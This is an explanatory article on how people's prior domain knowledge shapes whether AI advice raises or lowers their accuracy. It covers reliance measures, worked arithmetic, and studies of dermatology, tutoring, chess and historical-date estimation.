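# Prior domain knowledge and who benefits from AI advice

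## What does it mean to gain or lose accuracy from AI advice?

People now use AI advice to answer many questions, such as what a mark on the skin is or whether a used car is overpriced, but they usually still make the final decision. Researchers in human–AI decision-making compare how often people are right with and without this advice. The difference varies considerably from person to person, partly because of prior domain knowledge, which is what someone already knows about the subject before receiving the advice.

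*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an AI error that misled members of the public in an experiment. The AI predicted that a mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, when it was in fact benign, though irregular in a way that doctors call dysplastic. A large language model then generated reasons for the prediction, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A layperson who had thought the mole was harmless might look again, see that the halves really don't match, and change a right answer to a wrong one.

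A doctor looking at the same screen sees the same asymmetry but knows that benign moles can have it too. Xu made roughly this point in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article marking the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Xu said that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced user the explanation may itself become part of the evidence.

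If the mole had been a melanoma, the layperson would have corrected a possibly fatal mistake by believing the AI. The doctor might have recognised the melanoma without help and gained nothing from the advice, or might have thought the mole harmless, distrusted the AI and stayed wrong. Whether knowledge makes AI advice more or less valuable therefore depends on how often each of these outcomes occurs.

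### Answer, advice, answer

In the usual experiment, a participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI and found a sequence like this in 20 of them.

Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with 623 members of the public. Each participant judged whether 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, once with the AI's prediction and once without. The researchers sampled the images so that the AI was right on exactly ten of them. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it first and reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. In a parallel experiment, 153 primary care physicians went through the same two rounds with a much harder task, typing in the names of the diseases they suspected. Because no physician did the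 mole task, comparing the two groups directly would mix the effect of knowledge with the effect of the task. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who had less expertise in dermatology.

Without a person's first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI followed its advice or already thought the same. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes access to the person's own prediction, because researchers need it to compare the final decisions with what the person alone, the AI alone, or the best possible combination of the two would have achieved.

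On a two-answer question, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right. That leaves four outcomes, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, define along lines that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed earlier:

| First answer | AI advice | Second answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI |
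| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |

The table leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, these cases provide no information about reliance.

Let r be how often a person with a wrong first answer switches when the advice is right, and let w be how often a person with a right first answer switches when the advice is wrong. The under-reliance rate is 1 − r, and the over-reliance rate is w. Fully appropriate reliance means r = 1 and w = 0. Deference, which is following the AI whether or not it is right, makes r and w nearly equal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, raises w. Many papers report "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".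 By the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), these are r and 1 − w.

A common alternative combines r and w into one switch fraction, the share of all disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis report it. On its own, it doesn't show how well people distinguish right advice from wrong advice. If the AI is right in half the disagreements, someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice has a switch fraction of 50%, and so, on average, does someone who decides by tossing a coin.

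Researchers use the word "over-reliance" in two ways. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this convention in an experiment where 47 trained tutors and 48 recruits from the online platform Prolific judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. On items where the AI was wrong, the tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time when they saw the AI's label and 51.6% of the time when they saw no label. Only the difference of about 14 points can reflect the advice.

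The same problem affects a finding from Xu and colleagues. They labelled participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct, and found that deferential laypeople had been less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% against 72.5% for everyone else. But each layperson saw only two wrong predictions, so someone who ignored the AI could still be labelled deferential by getting both of those images wrong. A person who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of doing so (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 4% for a person who is right 80% of the time. The labelling method therefore creates some of the gap between the groups. People who know less may also defer more, but separate switch rates would be needed to tell how much each explains.

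For numerical estimates, such as a price or a probability, people can move part of the way, so researchers use a sliding measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone values a car at 10,000 euros, sees an AI estimate of 14,000 and settles on 11,000. They have moved 1,000 of the 4,000 euros between their estimate and the AI's, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

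Giving AI advice a low weight can be correct. If neither the person nor the AI leans systematically high or low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the average squared error is V / (V + A), where V is the person's average squared error and A is the AI's. A novice whose typical error is twice the AI's should therefore give the advice a weight of 0.8, while an expert whose typical error is half the AI's should give it 0.2. Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants, so researchers can identify it only if they know how accurate both the person and the AI are.

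### Four ways to count as an expert

All of this depends on how knowledge is measured. Researchers sort people into novices and experts by training, years of experience, test scores or self-rating, and these criteria can produce very different groupings.

In the tutoring experiment, participants counted as experts if they had professional training as tutors. Without AI, these tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the novices, recruited through Prolific, 71.4%, a difference well within chance. Every participant had first completed a short module on effective praise, which may have evened out the groups' accuracy. With similar unaided accuracy, the experts had no more correct answers to lose to bad advice than the novices did. If the two groups use advice differently, something else must explain it, perhaps how much the tutors trust their own judgment.

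The physicians in the dermatology study had between 1 and 25 years in practice, with an average of six. On the free-text task, their first diagnosis without AI was right 11.5% of the time. They worked from a photograph alone, without a history or an examination, and could name any of hundreds of diseases, so the low score doesn't mean they were bad doctors. The laypeople, who chose between two answers, scored 69.7%. A professional title therefore doesn't determine someone's accuracy on a particular set of questions.

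A test on similar questions comes closest to measuring unaided accuracy, and it is the most useful measure for the arithmetic below. However, it doesn't measure whether a person can recognise a bad argument for a wrong answer. Two people with the same score may differ a lot in this ability if one learned the subject while the other mainly practised for the test.

Self-ratings are the easiest measure of expertise to collect and arguably the least trustworthy, yet Raees and Papangelis find that studies mostly capture expertise through fixed self-reports. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), researchers asked 61 dermatologists to rate their expertise in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, and compared the ratings with how much accuracy each dermatologist gained when the AI's prediction came with an explanation. The correlation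 was −0.08, effectively zero. This could mean that knowledge made no difference to the value of explanations, or that the self-ratings were a poor guide to knowledge. Von Felten and colleagues summarise *Knowing About Knowing* as finding that people who overestimate their own ability tend to under-rely on AI when they are wrong. A high self-rating can therefore go with rejecting good advice for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the subject.

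Experts are also scarce in the data. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers.

### The accounting

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person working alone is right with probability h, the unaided accuracy, and the AI is right with probability a. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Assume also that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

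Advice can then help only where the AI is right and the person is wrong. This happens on a share a(1 − h) of all questions, and the person switches on a fraction r of them. Advice can do harm only where the AI is wrong and the person is right, which happens on a share (1 − a)h, and there the person switches on a fraction w. Subtracting the harm from the help gives

change in accuracy = a(1 − h)r − (1 − a)hw

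Prior domain knowledge affects this formula in two ways. It raises h, which leaves fewer errors for good advice to correct and more right answers for bad advice to spoil. It should also help people tell right advice from wrong, which widens the gap between r and w. The first effect (fewer errors to correct) reduces the gain from advice and the second (better separation) increases it, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether experts or novices benefit more.

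In an invented example, a novice and an expert each answer 100 questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. The novice would get 60 right alone and switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong. The expert would get 80 right alone and switches in 40% of disagreements when the AI is right and 10% when it is wrong. The AI is right and the novice wrong on 32 questions, and the novice switches on 25.6 of them. The novice is right and the AI wrong on 12 questions, and the novice switches on 9.6 of them, for a net gain of 16 correct answers. For the expert, each kind of disagreement occurs on 16 questions. The expert corrects 6.4 errors and gives up 1.6 right answers, for a net gain of 4.8.

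| Per 100 questions | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice, AI right 80% of the time | 25.6 | 9.6 | +16 | 76% |
| Expert, AI right 80% of the time | 6.4 | 1.6 | +4.8 | 84.8% |
| Novice, AI right 50% of the time | 16 | 24 | −8 | 52% |
| Expert, AI right 50% of the time | 4 | 4 | 0 | 80% |

With the good AI, the novice gains more than three times as much as the expert, and the accuracy gap between them narrows from 20 points to under 9. With an AI that does no better than chance, the novice loses 8 points, the expert's accuracy doesn't change, and the gap widens to 28. The example keeps the switch rates fixed while the AI gets worse, which may overstate the novice's loss, since a person who gets feedback may notice a bad AI and stop following it. But an AI that is right 80% of the time overall can easily be right only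 half the time on some unusual subset of cases, and a user who gets no feedback has no way to tell when a case belongs to that subset.

The expert gained 4.8 points, but someone who rejected wrong advice just as reliably and accepted right advice 80% of the time would gain 11.2. The 6.4-point difference is due to under-reliance. Separation and caution are different things, because an expert can be good at spotting bad advice and still turn down too much good advice.

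Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a gain. The change in accuracy is positive when

r / w > [h / (1 − h)] / [a / (1 − a)]

h / (1 − h) is the odds that the person is right: 4 for someone who is right 80% of the time, 1.5 for someone who is right 60% of the time. So for the person to gain accuracy, the ratio of the switch rates must exceed the person's odds divided by the AI's odds. The expert in the example has a ratio of 0.4 to 0.1, which is 4. With the 80% AI, any ratio above 1 is enough, so the expert gains. With the 50% AI, the ratio must exceed 4, so the expert neither gains nor loses accuracy. The required ratio rises quickly for very accurate people. A specialist who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19, and to gain from the 80% AI must accept right advice nearly five times as readily as wrong advice.

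For someone with no ability to tell right advice from wrong, r equals w. Write s for this common rate, and the whole formula collapses to

change in accuracy = s(a − h)

Such a person gains only if the AI is more accurate than they are. Their accuracy moves some fraction of the way toward the AI's, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. The novice's 76%, for example, lies between 60% and 80%. The expert's 84.8% is higher than either the expert or the AI achieves alone, which is possible only with separation. Outperforming both seems to be rare in practice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of human and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

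The collapsed formula also shows that an average gain isn't enough to determine whether people can tell good advice from bad. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, AI assistance raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The AI was right on 83.3% of the images, so participants closed about 45% of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. They would have gained as much on average by switching to the AI's answer in a random 45% of disagreements. They may have had some sense of which advice was good, but checking this requires separate switch rates for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

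Knowing how often people follow the AI is also not enough to tell whether they gain or lose accuracy from its advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example where the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

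An experiment with used-car prices shows the difference between following AI advice more often and getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right in 61.8% of cases. Those who also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications were right in 66.9%. Agreement with right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. (These rates cover all the advice, since participants gave no first answer of their own.) People mostly agreed with the AI more often, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the same rates held for an AI that was right half the time, accuracy would be almost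 the same in both groups, at 55.8% with only the overall verdict and 56.4% with the added information.

### When person and AI make the same mistakes

The independence assumption is convenient but usually false, because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, a blurred photograph is a problem for both the dermatologist and the software.

The tutoring experiment allows a direct check of whether people's errors are independent of the AI's, because Chen and colleagues had people judge some of the items with no AI label. Tutors were wrong on 25.1% of the items that the AI got right and 51.6% of the items that it got wrong, whereas the two rates should have been equal if the errors were independent. For the Prolific recruits, the rates were 22.3% and 53.6%. On a two-answer question, a person and an AI that are both wrong must give the same answer, so the AI's advice would appear to confirm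 the person's mistake.

The accounting formula needs only one more term to cover this. Let d be the extra share of questions that both get wrong, over and above the (1 − a)(1 − h) that independence implies. The person's total number of errors is fixed, so each additional shared error removes a case in which the AI could have corrected the person. The AI's total number of errors is fixed too, so the same shared error also removes a case in which the AI could have misled the person. Both pools of disagreement shrink by d, and the result is

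change in accuracy = a(1 − h)r − (1 − a)hw − d(r − w)

For someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, r − w is zero and the last term disappears. The novice in the worked example gains 16 points from the 80% AI however much their errors overlap, because the overlap prevents as many harmful changes of answer as helpful ones. The expert's gain does depend on the overlap. Under independence, the expert and the 80% AI would both be wrong on 4 questions in 100. If they are both wrong on 12, d is 8 points and the expert's gain drops from 4.8 points to 2.4. The gain is zero if all their errors coincide, because they then never disagree, and 6 points if none do. Overlapping errors therefore reduce the gain only for people whose knowledge lets them judge the advice.

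In the tutoring data, d is about 4 points for the tutors and 5 for the recruits. An overlap of that size would lower accuracy by a little over one point for a person with the expert's switch rates, which is noticeable compared with a gain of 4.8 points.

The overlap probably grows with knowledge, though the tutoring experiment can't show this because its two groups were equally accurate. A novice makes many mistakes on easy cases, where the AI is usually right. An expert's remaining mistakes are mostly on hard cases, and if those are also hard for the AI, it can correct even fewer of them than the independent formula implies. But the cases that are hard for a person may not be the ones that are hard for an AI. Xu and colleagues looked at images on which either people or the AI did much better, and found that the AI tended to outperform people where the signs of disease were subtle and to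 struggle with atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image. A doctor who has seen many unusual presentations would complement such an AI well.

Overlap matters for numerical estimates as well. If a person and an AI have typical errors of the same size, the best weight of advice is one half whether or not the errors are related, but the benefit of averaging depends heavily on how related they are. Averaging cuts the typical error by about 29% if the errors are unrelated, and by about 11% if they have a correlation of 0.6. The person also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, which happens when they treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though it rests on the same features of the same image. Radiologists are among those who make mistakes when combining such evidence.

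## How did knowledge shape the use of advice before modern AI?

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before any of it came from AI. In their standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The advisor usually gives a number without reasons, and the judge is free to ignore it. Most of the human–AI experiments in the previous section follow the same sequence, so it makes sense to look for an effect of knowledge in the older results.

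### Advice from another person

Knowledge usually goes along with age, profession and confidence, so its effect is hard to isolate. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) created differences in knowledge in the laboratory by giving people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task. They then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. People took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility for a serious mistake.

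*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports that people in that experiment moved only about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this pattern egocentric discounting. It measured the weight of advice in three studies and how much people would pay for advice in a fourth. Participants formed opinions of advisers quickly, and advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than they could gain one. In one study, participants still discounted the advice even though they saw the correct answer after every question and could track how good the advice was.

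The most direct test of whether people who know more use advice differently comes from Yaniv's 2004 paper. He had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events from the last 300 years. Each student then saw their own answer on a computer next to another student's, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and gave a final estimate. Students earned a small bonus for accurate final estimates. Yaniv split them into a more knowledgeable half and a less knowledgeable half based on the average error of their first estimates. In a second study, with 48 students and 24 questions, the computer picked advice that was near the student's own answer, far from it, or in between.

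| Group | Weight of advice | Average error before advice | Average error after advice | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, more knowledgeable | 0.20 | 46.3 years | 38.9 years | 7.4 years |
| Study 1, less knowledgeable | 0.33 | 66.0 years | 50.7 years | 15.3 years |
| Study 2, more knowledgeable | 0.26 | 35.4 years | 33.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Study 2, less knowledgeable | 0.49 | 63.5 years | 46.7 years | 16.8 years |

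(The weights for Study 2 are averages over the three distances.)

The less knowledgeable students moved further toward the advice and gained more from it, as the accounting in the previous section would suggest. The difference in gains could have been due to chance in the first study but was clear in the second. But it probably overstates the effect of knowledge, because Yaniv sorted the students by the same errors that the advice could then correct. A student who happened to guess badly on those questions was placed in the less knowledgeable half and also had more to gain. Sorting the students by a separate history test would have avoided this problem.

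In the second study, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and only 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable students showed no such decline. Yaniv suggests that people who know a lot take a large gap to mean that the adviser is wrong, while people who know little doubt their own answer. Discounting distant advice is reasonable for someone who is usually close to the truth, but it fails when that person is badly wrong, because good advice will then be far from their answer and get the least weight.

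Yaniv's third study comes closest to testing whether knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad. A computer generated advice for 76 students by shifting their own answers up or down by a fixed number of years, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The more knowledgeable students gave helpful advice an average weight of 0.31 and unhelpful advice 0.23, compared with 0.37 and 0.32 for the less knowledgeable. Both groups could tell the difference to some extent, and the more knowledgeable students' advantage in doing so was too small to be reliable overall. When the advice was furthest from their own answers, the less knowledgeable students gave more weight to unhelpful advice than to helpful advice (0.34 against 0.29), while the more knowledgeable gave it less (0.18 against 0.27). Knowledge seems to have made people more cautious about all advice and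 only slightly better at judging it.

### Why people stay close to their own estimate

In Yaniv's sample question, a judge estimates when the Suez Canal opened. The judge first answers 1905, and the adviser answers 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge is 36 years too late and the adviser 39 years too early, but their average, 1867.5, is almost exactly right. Averaging works because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If both errors are on the same side, the average is still no worse than picking one of the two answers at random. When two estimates are equally good, the natural benchmark is therefore to give the advice a weight of one half, but people give it much less. A judge who gave it 0.27, the average weight in Yaniv's first study, would have answered about 1885.

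Giving advice too little weight reduces accuracy less than it might seem. If the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 cuts the typical error by 22%, compared with 29% for weighting both equally. Yaniv's students reduced their average error by about 20%. He calculated that the best weight would have been 0.44, but that moving the extra 0.17 on every question would have improved the final estimates by only another 3–6%, a difference within chance. For numerical estimates, most of the benefit comes from giving the advice some weight. In a choice between two answers, however, a small move towards the right one still leaves the final answer wrong unless the person switches.

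In Yaniv's first study, egocentric discounting was at least as large among the less knowledgeable students as among the more knowledgeable ones. The advisers' average error was 49.6 years. Under the rule from the previous section, the more knowledgeable students should have given the advice a weight of roughly 0.47, but they gave it 0.20. The less knowledgeable students should have given it roughly 0.64, but they gave it 0.33. These recommended weights are approximate because they use average errors in place of squared ones and assume unrelated errors. The less knowledgeable students were right to move further toward the advice, but they fell short by about 0.31, compared with 0.27 for the more knowledgeable.

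Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they have access to their own reasons but not to the adviser's. A student who remembers something about nineteenth-century steamships can use it to support their own date, but sees only the date the other student gave. People who know more can recall more reasons, so they stay closer to their own estimates. Overconfidence is another possible explanation, since people tend to overestimate how likely their knowledge is to be correct. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, describes an experiment in which people estimated the number of coins in a photographed jar. They discounted advice less when the photograph was blurred, and their lower confidence fully accounted for the change.

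*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment that tested two explanations for why people overweight their own estimates, access to their own reasons and inflated beliefs about themselves, and found that neither adequately explained it. Participants tended to average when they combined two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, even though they had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. A later chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that discounting advice may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting people too easily can do serious harm. Participants may bring this habit to experiments where the advisers are honest and that danger is absent.

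### Advice from a formula

A formula can be far more accurate than the person it advises, so discounting its advice can lose much more accuracy. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a simple rule for a judgment about baseball players and compared those who knew baseball well with those who knew less. The more knowledgeable group was more confident but used the rule less and was less accurate. Their knowledge gave them reasons to depart from the rule, and those departures made their judgments worse overall.

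*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) similarly found that professionals relied on an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. Participants made a numerical forecast, such as the probability that North American countries would impose sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and then received advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a person. Lay people generally gave it more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm. This preference was weaker among the professionals, who made forecasts regularly as part of their work and whom NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019) identifies as working in national security.

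Both experiments go further than the prediction that experts gain less from advice because they have fewer errors to correct. In the baseball task, people who knew more did worse than people who knew less. This can happen when the rule is more accurate than every participant and knowledge does little to show when the rule is wrong. By the condition in the previous section, anyone less accurate than the rule gains by switching to its answer, even at random, so someone who can't tell when the rule is wrong does best to follow it every time. Logg's professionals, however, were experts in the sense that they made forecasts regularly, which doesn't mean they made them well. Their result shows that experienced professionals can rely on advice too little and lose accuracy as a result, but it leaves open whether the most accurate forecasters would have made the same mistake.

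### Whether to move, and how far

An average weight of advice of 0.27 could mean that everyone moves about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that about a quarter of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. Yaniv's data look more like a mixture. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of cases, around 0.5 in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of advice with an "activation-integration" model. A person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation), and then how far to change their answer (integration). The researchers recruited more than 1,100 online workers for tasks such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm in a post. Participants answered on a sliding scale between two labels, saw advice attributed either to an AI or to other people, and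 answered again. The researchers counted participants as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

Participants changed their answers in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the task and the supposed source of the advice. They did so more often when they believed the source was good at the task. On sarcasm, for instance, where most people expected humans to do better, 39.8% of answers changed after advice labelled as human and 34.0% after the same advice labelled as AI. But among people who changed their answers, the label had no detectable effect on how much they changed them.

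The researchers then tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Those with more years of practice used the advice less often, but experience had no significant effect on how far they shifted their answers when they did use it. If the researchers scaled years of practice as they did the variables in their main analysis, about 8.6 more years cut the odds of changing an answer by more than half. With so few participants, this estimate is very imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero.

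If the result holds up, experience determines whether people consider advice at all. Measures that help experts combine two estimates more accurately would then do little, because experts have often dismissed the advice by then. However, the model doesn't show whether people consider the right advice. Its measure of activation also includes people who became more confident because the AI agreed with them, so a lower activation rate doesn't necessarily mean that experienced dermatologists rejected more correct advice.

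### Chess players and a stronger adviser

If people who know less have more errors to correct, good advice should narrow the gap between them and people who know more. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) tested this in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* with 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. Each player judged how large an advantage one side had in 20 positions, choosing from four answers, and could revise their answers after seeing an adviser's. For ten positions the adviser was an International Master who was right 75% of the time. For the other ten it was a casual player who was right 15% of the time, worse than guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, and others knew only that either was equally likely. The researchers split the players into a higher and a lower half by official chess rating.

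With the strong adviser, the higher-rated half improved from 41.2% to 50.8% correct and the lower-rated half from 32.9% to 42.5%. Both gained 9.6 points, so the gap between them stayed at 8.3 points. If everyone had copied the master's answers, the lower-rated players would have closed that gap by gaining 8.3 points more than the others. The weak adviser lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in the higher-rated half and 3.3 in the lower-rated half, but both drops could be due to chance.

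The experiment was too small to rule out a modest narrowing. Its main test compared giving the good advice to the lower-rated players with giving it to the higher-rated ones. Players answered 40.5% of questions correctly overall under the first arrangement and 38.4% under the second. The researchers estimate that they could reliably have detected a difference of about six percentage points, but not a difference of two.

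Bouacida and colleagues explain the result by saying that lower-rated players lose more by ignoring good advice. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they calculate that these players missed out on 30.0 points of possible improvement, compared with 22.0 for the higher-rated players. But this mostly restates the result. The lower-rated players started about 8 points further below the master and gained the same amount as the higher-rated players, so they necessarily finished about 8 points further below. This doesn't explain why they didn't gain more.

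When lower-rated players disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, they kept their own answer less often than higher-rated players did (46.8% of the time, compared with 52.5%). The more important difference may be that they compromised more often, moving only part of the way toward the master's answer in 12.3% of disagreements, compared with 2.5% for higher-rated players. Compromise is a good policy for historical dates, but here it meant choosing an answer that neither the player nor the master had given, which could be right only if the master was wrong.

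The researchers suggest that weaker players may be more overconfident or care more about making their own decisions. Players know their ratings, so ignorance of their relative strength is an unlikely cause. Scores on a questionnaire about the desire for control didn't predict who kept their answers, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Causation may also run the other way, with players becoming stronger because they take advice well during training. In Lancaster University's article *Why don't we listen to experts?*, Foucart says that the strongest players were also the readiest to take an expert's advice when it could help them. The data support this only weakly, since higher-rated players adopted the known master's answer in 42.5% of disagreements and lower-rated players in 39.2%.

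Knowing who the adviser was clearly mattered. Lower-rated players adopted the master's answer in 39.2% of disagreements and the casual player's in 14.0%. For higher-rated players the gap was wider, at 42.5% and 9.5%. Among players who didn't know which adviser they had, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that either group could tell good advice from bad. Even players with years of experience seem to have relied on the adviser's reputation because the answers alone weren't enough to judge the advice by.

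### How can a novice judge an expert?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which experts to trust without sharing their knowledge. A novice can't directly check an expert's claim, or settle a disagreement between two experts, because the evidence is also out of reach. Goldman argued that indirect evidence can still justify trust, and he discussed five kinds: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

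A novice who can't evaluate an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman thought this could be some indication of who knows more, though he recognised that a polished performance can mislead. A user can ask an AI for unlimited arguments and replies to objections. But a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, as it did for the harmless mole in the dermatology experiment, so fluency is weak evidence that the answer is right.

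Agreement is also easy to obtain and overrate. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they reach their opinions at least partly independently. Asking the same AI twice is much like asking the guru and then a follower. A second model may be a better check, but less so if it shares much of the first model's training data and makes many of the same mistakes.

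For AI, the rough equivalents of credentials are independent evaluations and, for some medical software, regulatory approval. Interests are harder to assess. A user can usually find out which company sells an AI and what the company might gain, but not whether the training data left the system prone to error on cases like theirs.

Goldman considered track records perhaps the novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow the calculations behind the prediction of an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. It takes many such checks to establish a record. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large number of predictions can show which. Researchers can test an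 AI on thousands of cases with known answers, more than most human advisers could offer. The master's chess rating gave the players in Lebanon similar evidence.

However, a track record describes the adviser's overall accuracy, not whether a particular answer is right. A novice who would be right 60% of the time alone can learn from it that an AI is right 80% of the time, but not which 20% of its answers to reject. In the terms of the previous section, a track record helps a novice decide how often to switch but doesn't widen the gap between r and w, so a novice with nothing else to go on can at best match the AI. To do better, they need evidence that varies from case to case, such as an independent second opinion or a confidence estimate that is lower when the AI is wrong.

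## Do novices gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice?

In Yaniv's history experiments, people who knew more were more cautious about all advice but only slightly better at judging it. Researchers can study this question more closely with AI advice in medical diagnosis, because they know the correct answer and can measure how people's accuracy changes when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues. Their results are fairly clear for laypeople but much less clear for doctors, although news coverage has presented them as showing that AI errors mislead laypeople but not doctors.

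### Laypeople judging moles

The 623 laypeople first read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma and practised on two examples. The photographs they saw came from a pool of 82, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The predictions came from an image classifier that the researchers had trained for the task.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the advice. The simplest gave only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. The second added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and the third added similar photographs with the same label as the prediction. The fourth added a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can also process images.

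The classifier made each diagnosis, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain it to a layperson, whether it was right or wrong. They instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. Participants therefore read a one-sided case for whatever the classifier had predicted. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole at home gets the chatbot's own answer, perhaps with caveats, so the results may not carry over directly. The experiment also took place in spring 2024, and GPT-4V is now several generations old.

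The table breaks down the overall rise from 69.7% to 75.8% by version, in percentage points. It also gives the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out.

| Type of advice | AI right | AI wrong | Net change | Break-even AI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
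| Language-model reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

In every version, a wrong prediction cost people more than a right one gave them. They still came out ahead because each person saw ten right predictions and only two wrong ones. For the language-model reasons, the average change over the 12 photographs is

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65

which matches the reported gain of 7.7 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, making the same point. She said that the model hurt performance more when it was wrong than it helped when it was right, and that the team had simply been able to train very good models for this task.

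A less accurate AI would change the result. If people reacted to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, the gain would disappear when 13.4a = 21.1(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. This happens at about 61%. An AI that was right 70% of the time would add about 3 points, and one that was right half the time would subtract about 4. People might react differently to a worse AI, but only if they could tell it was worse.

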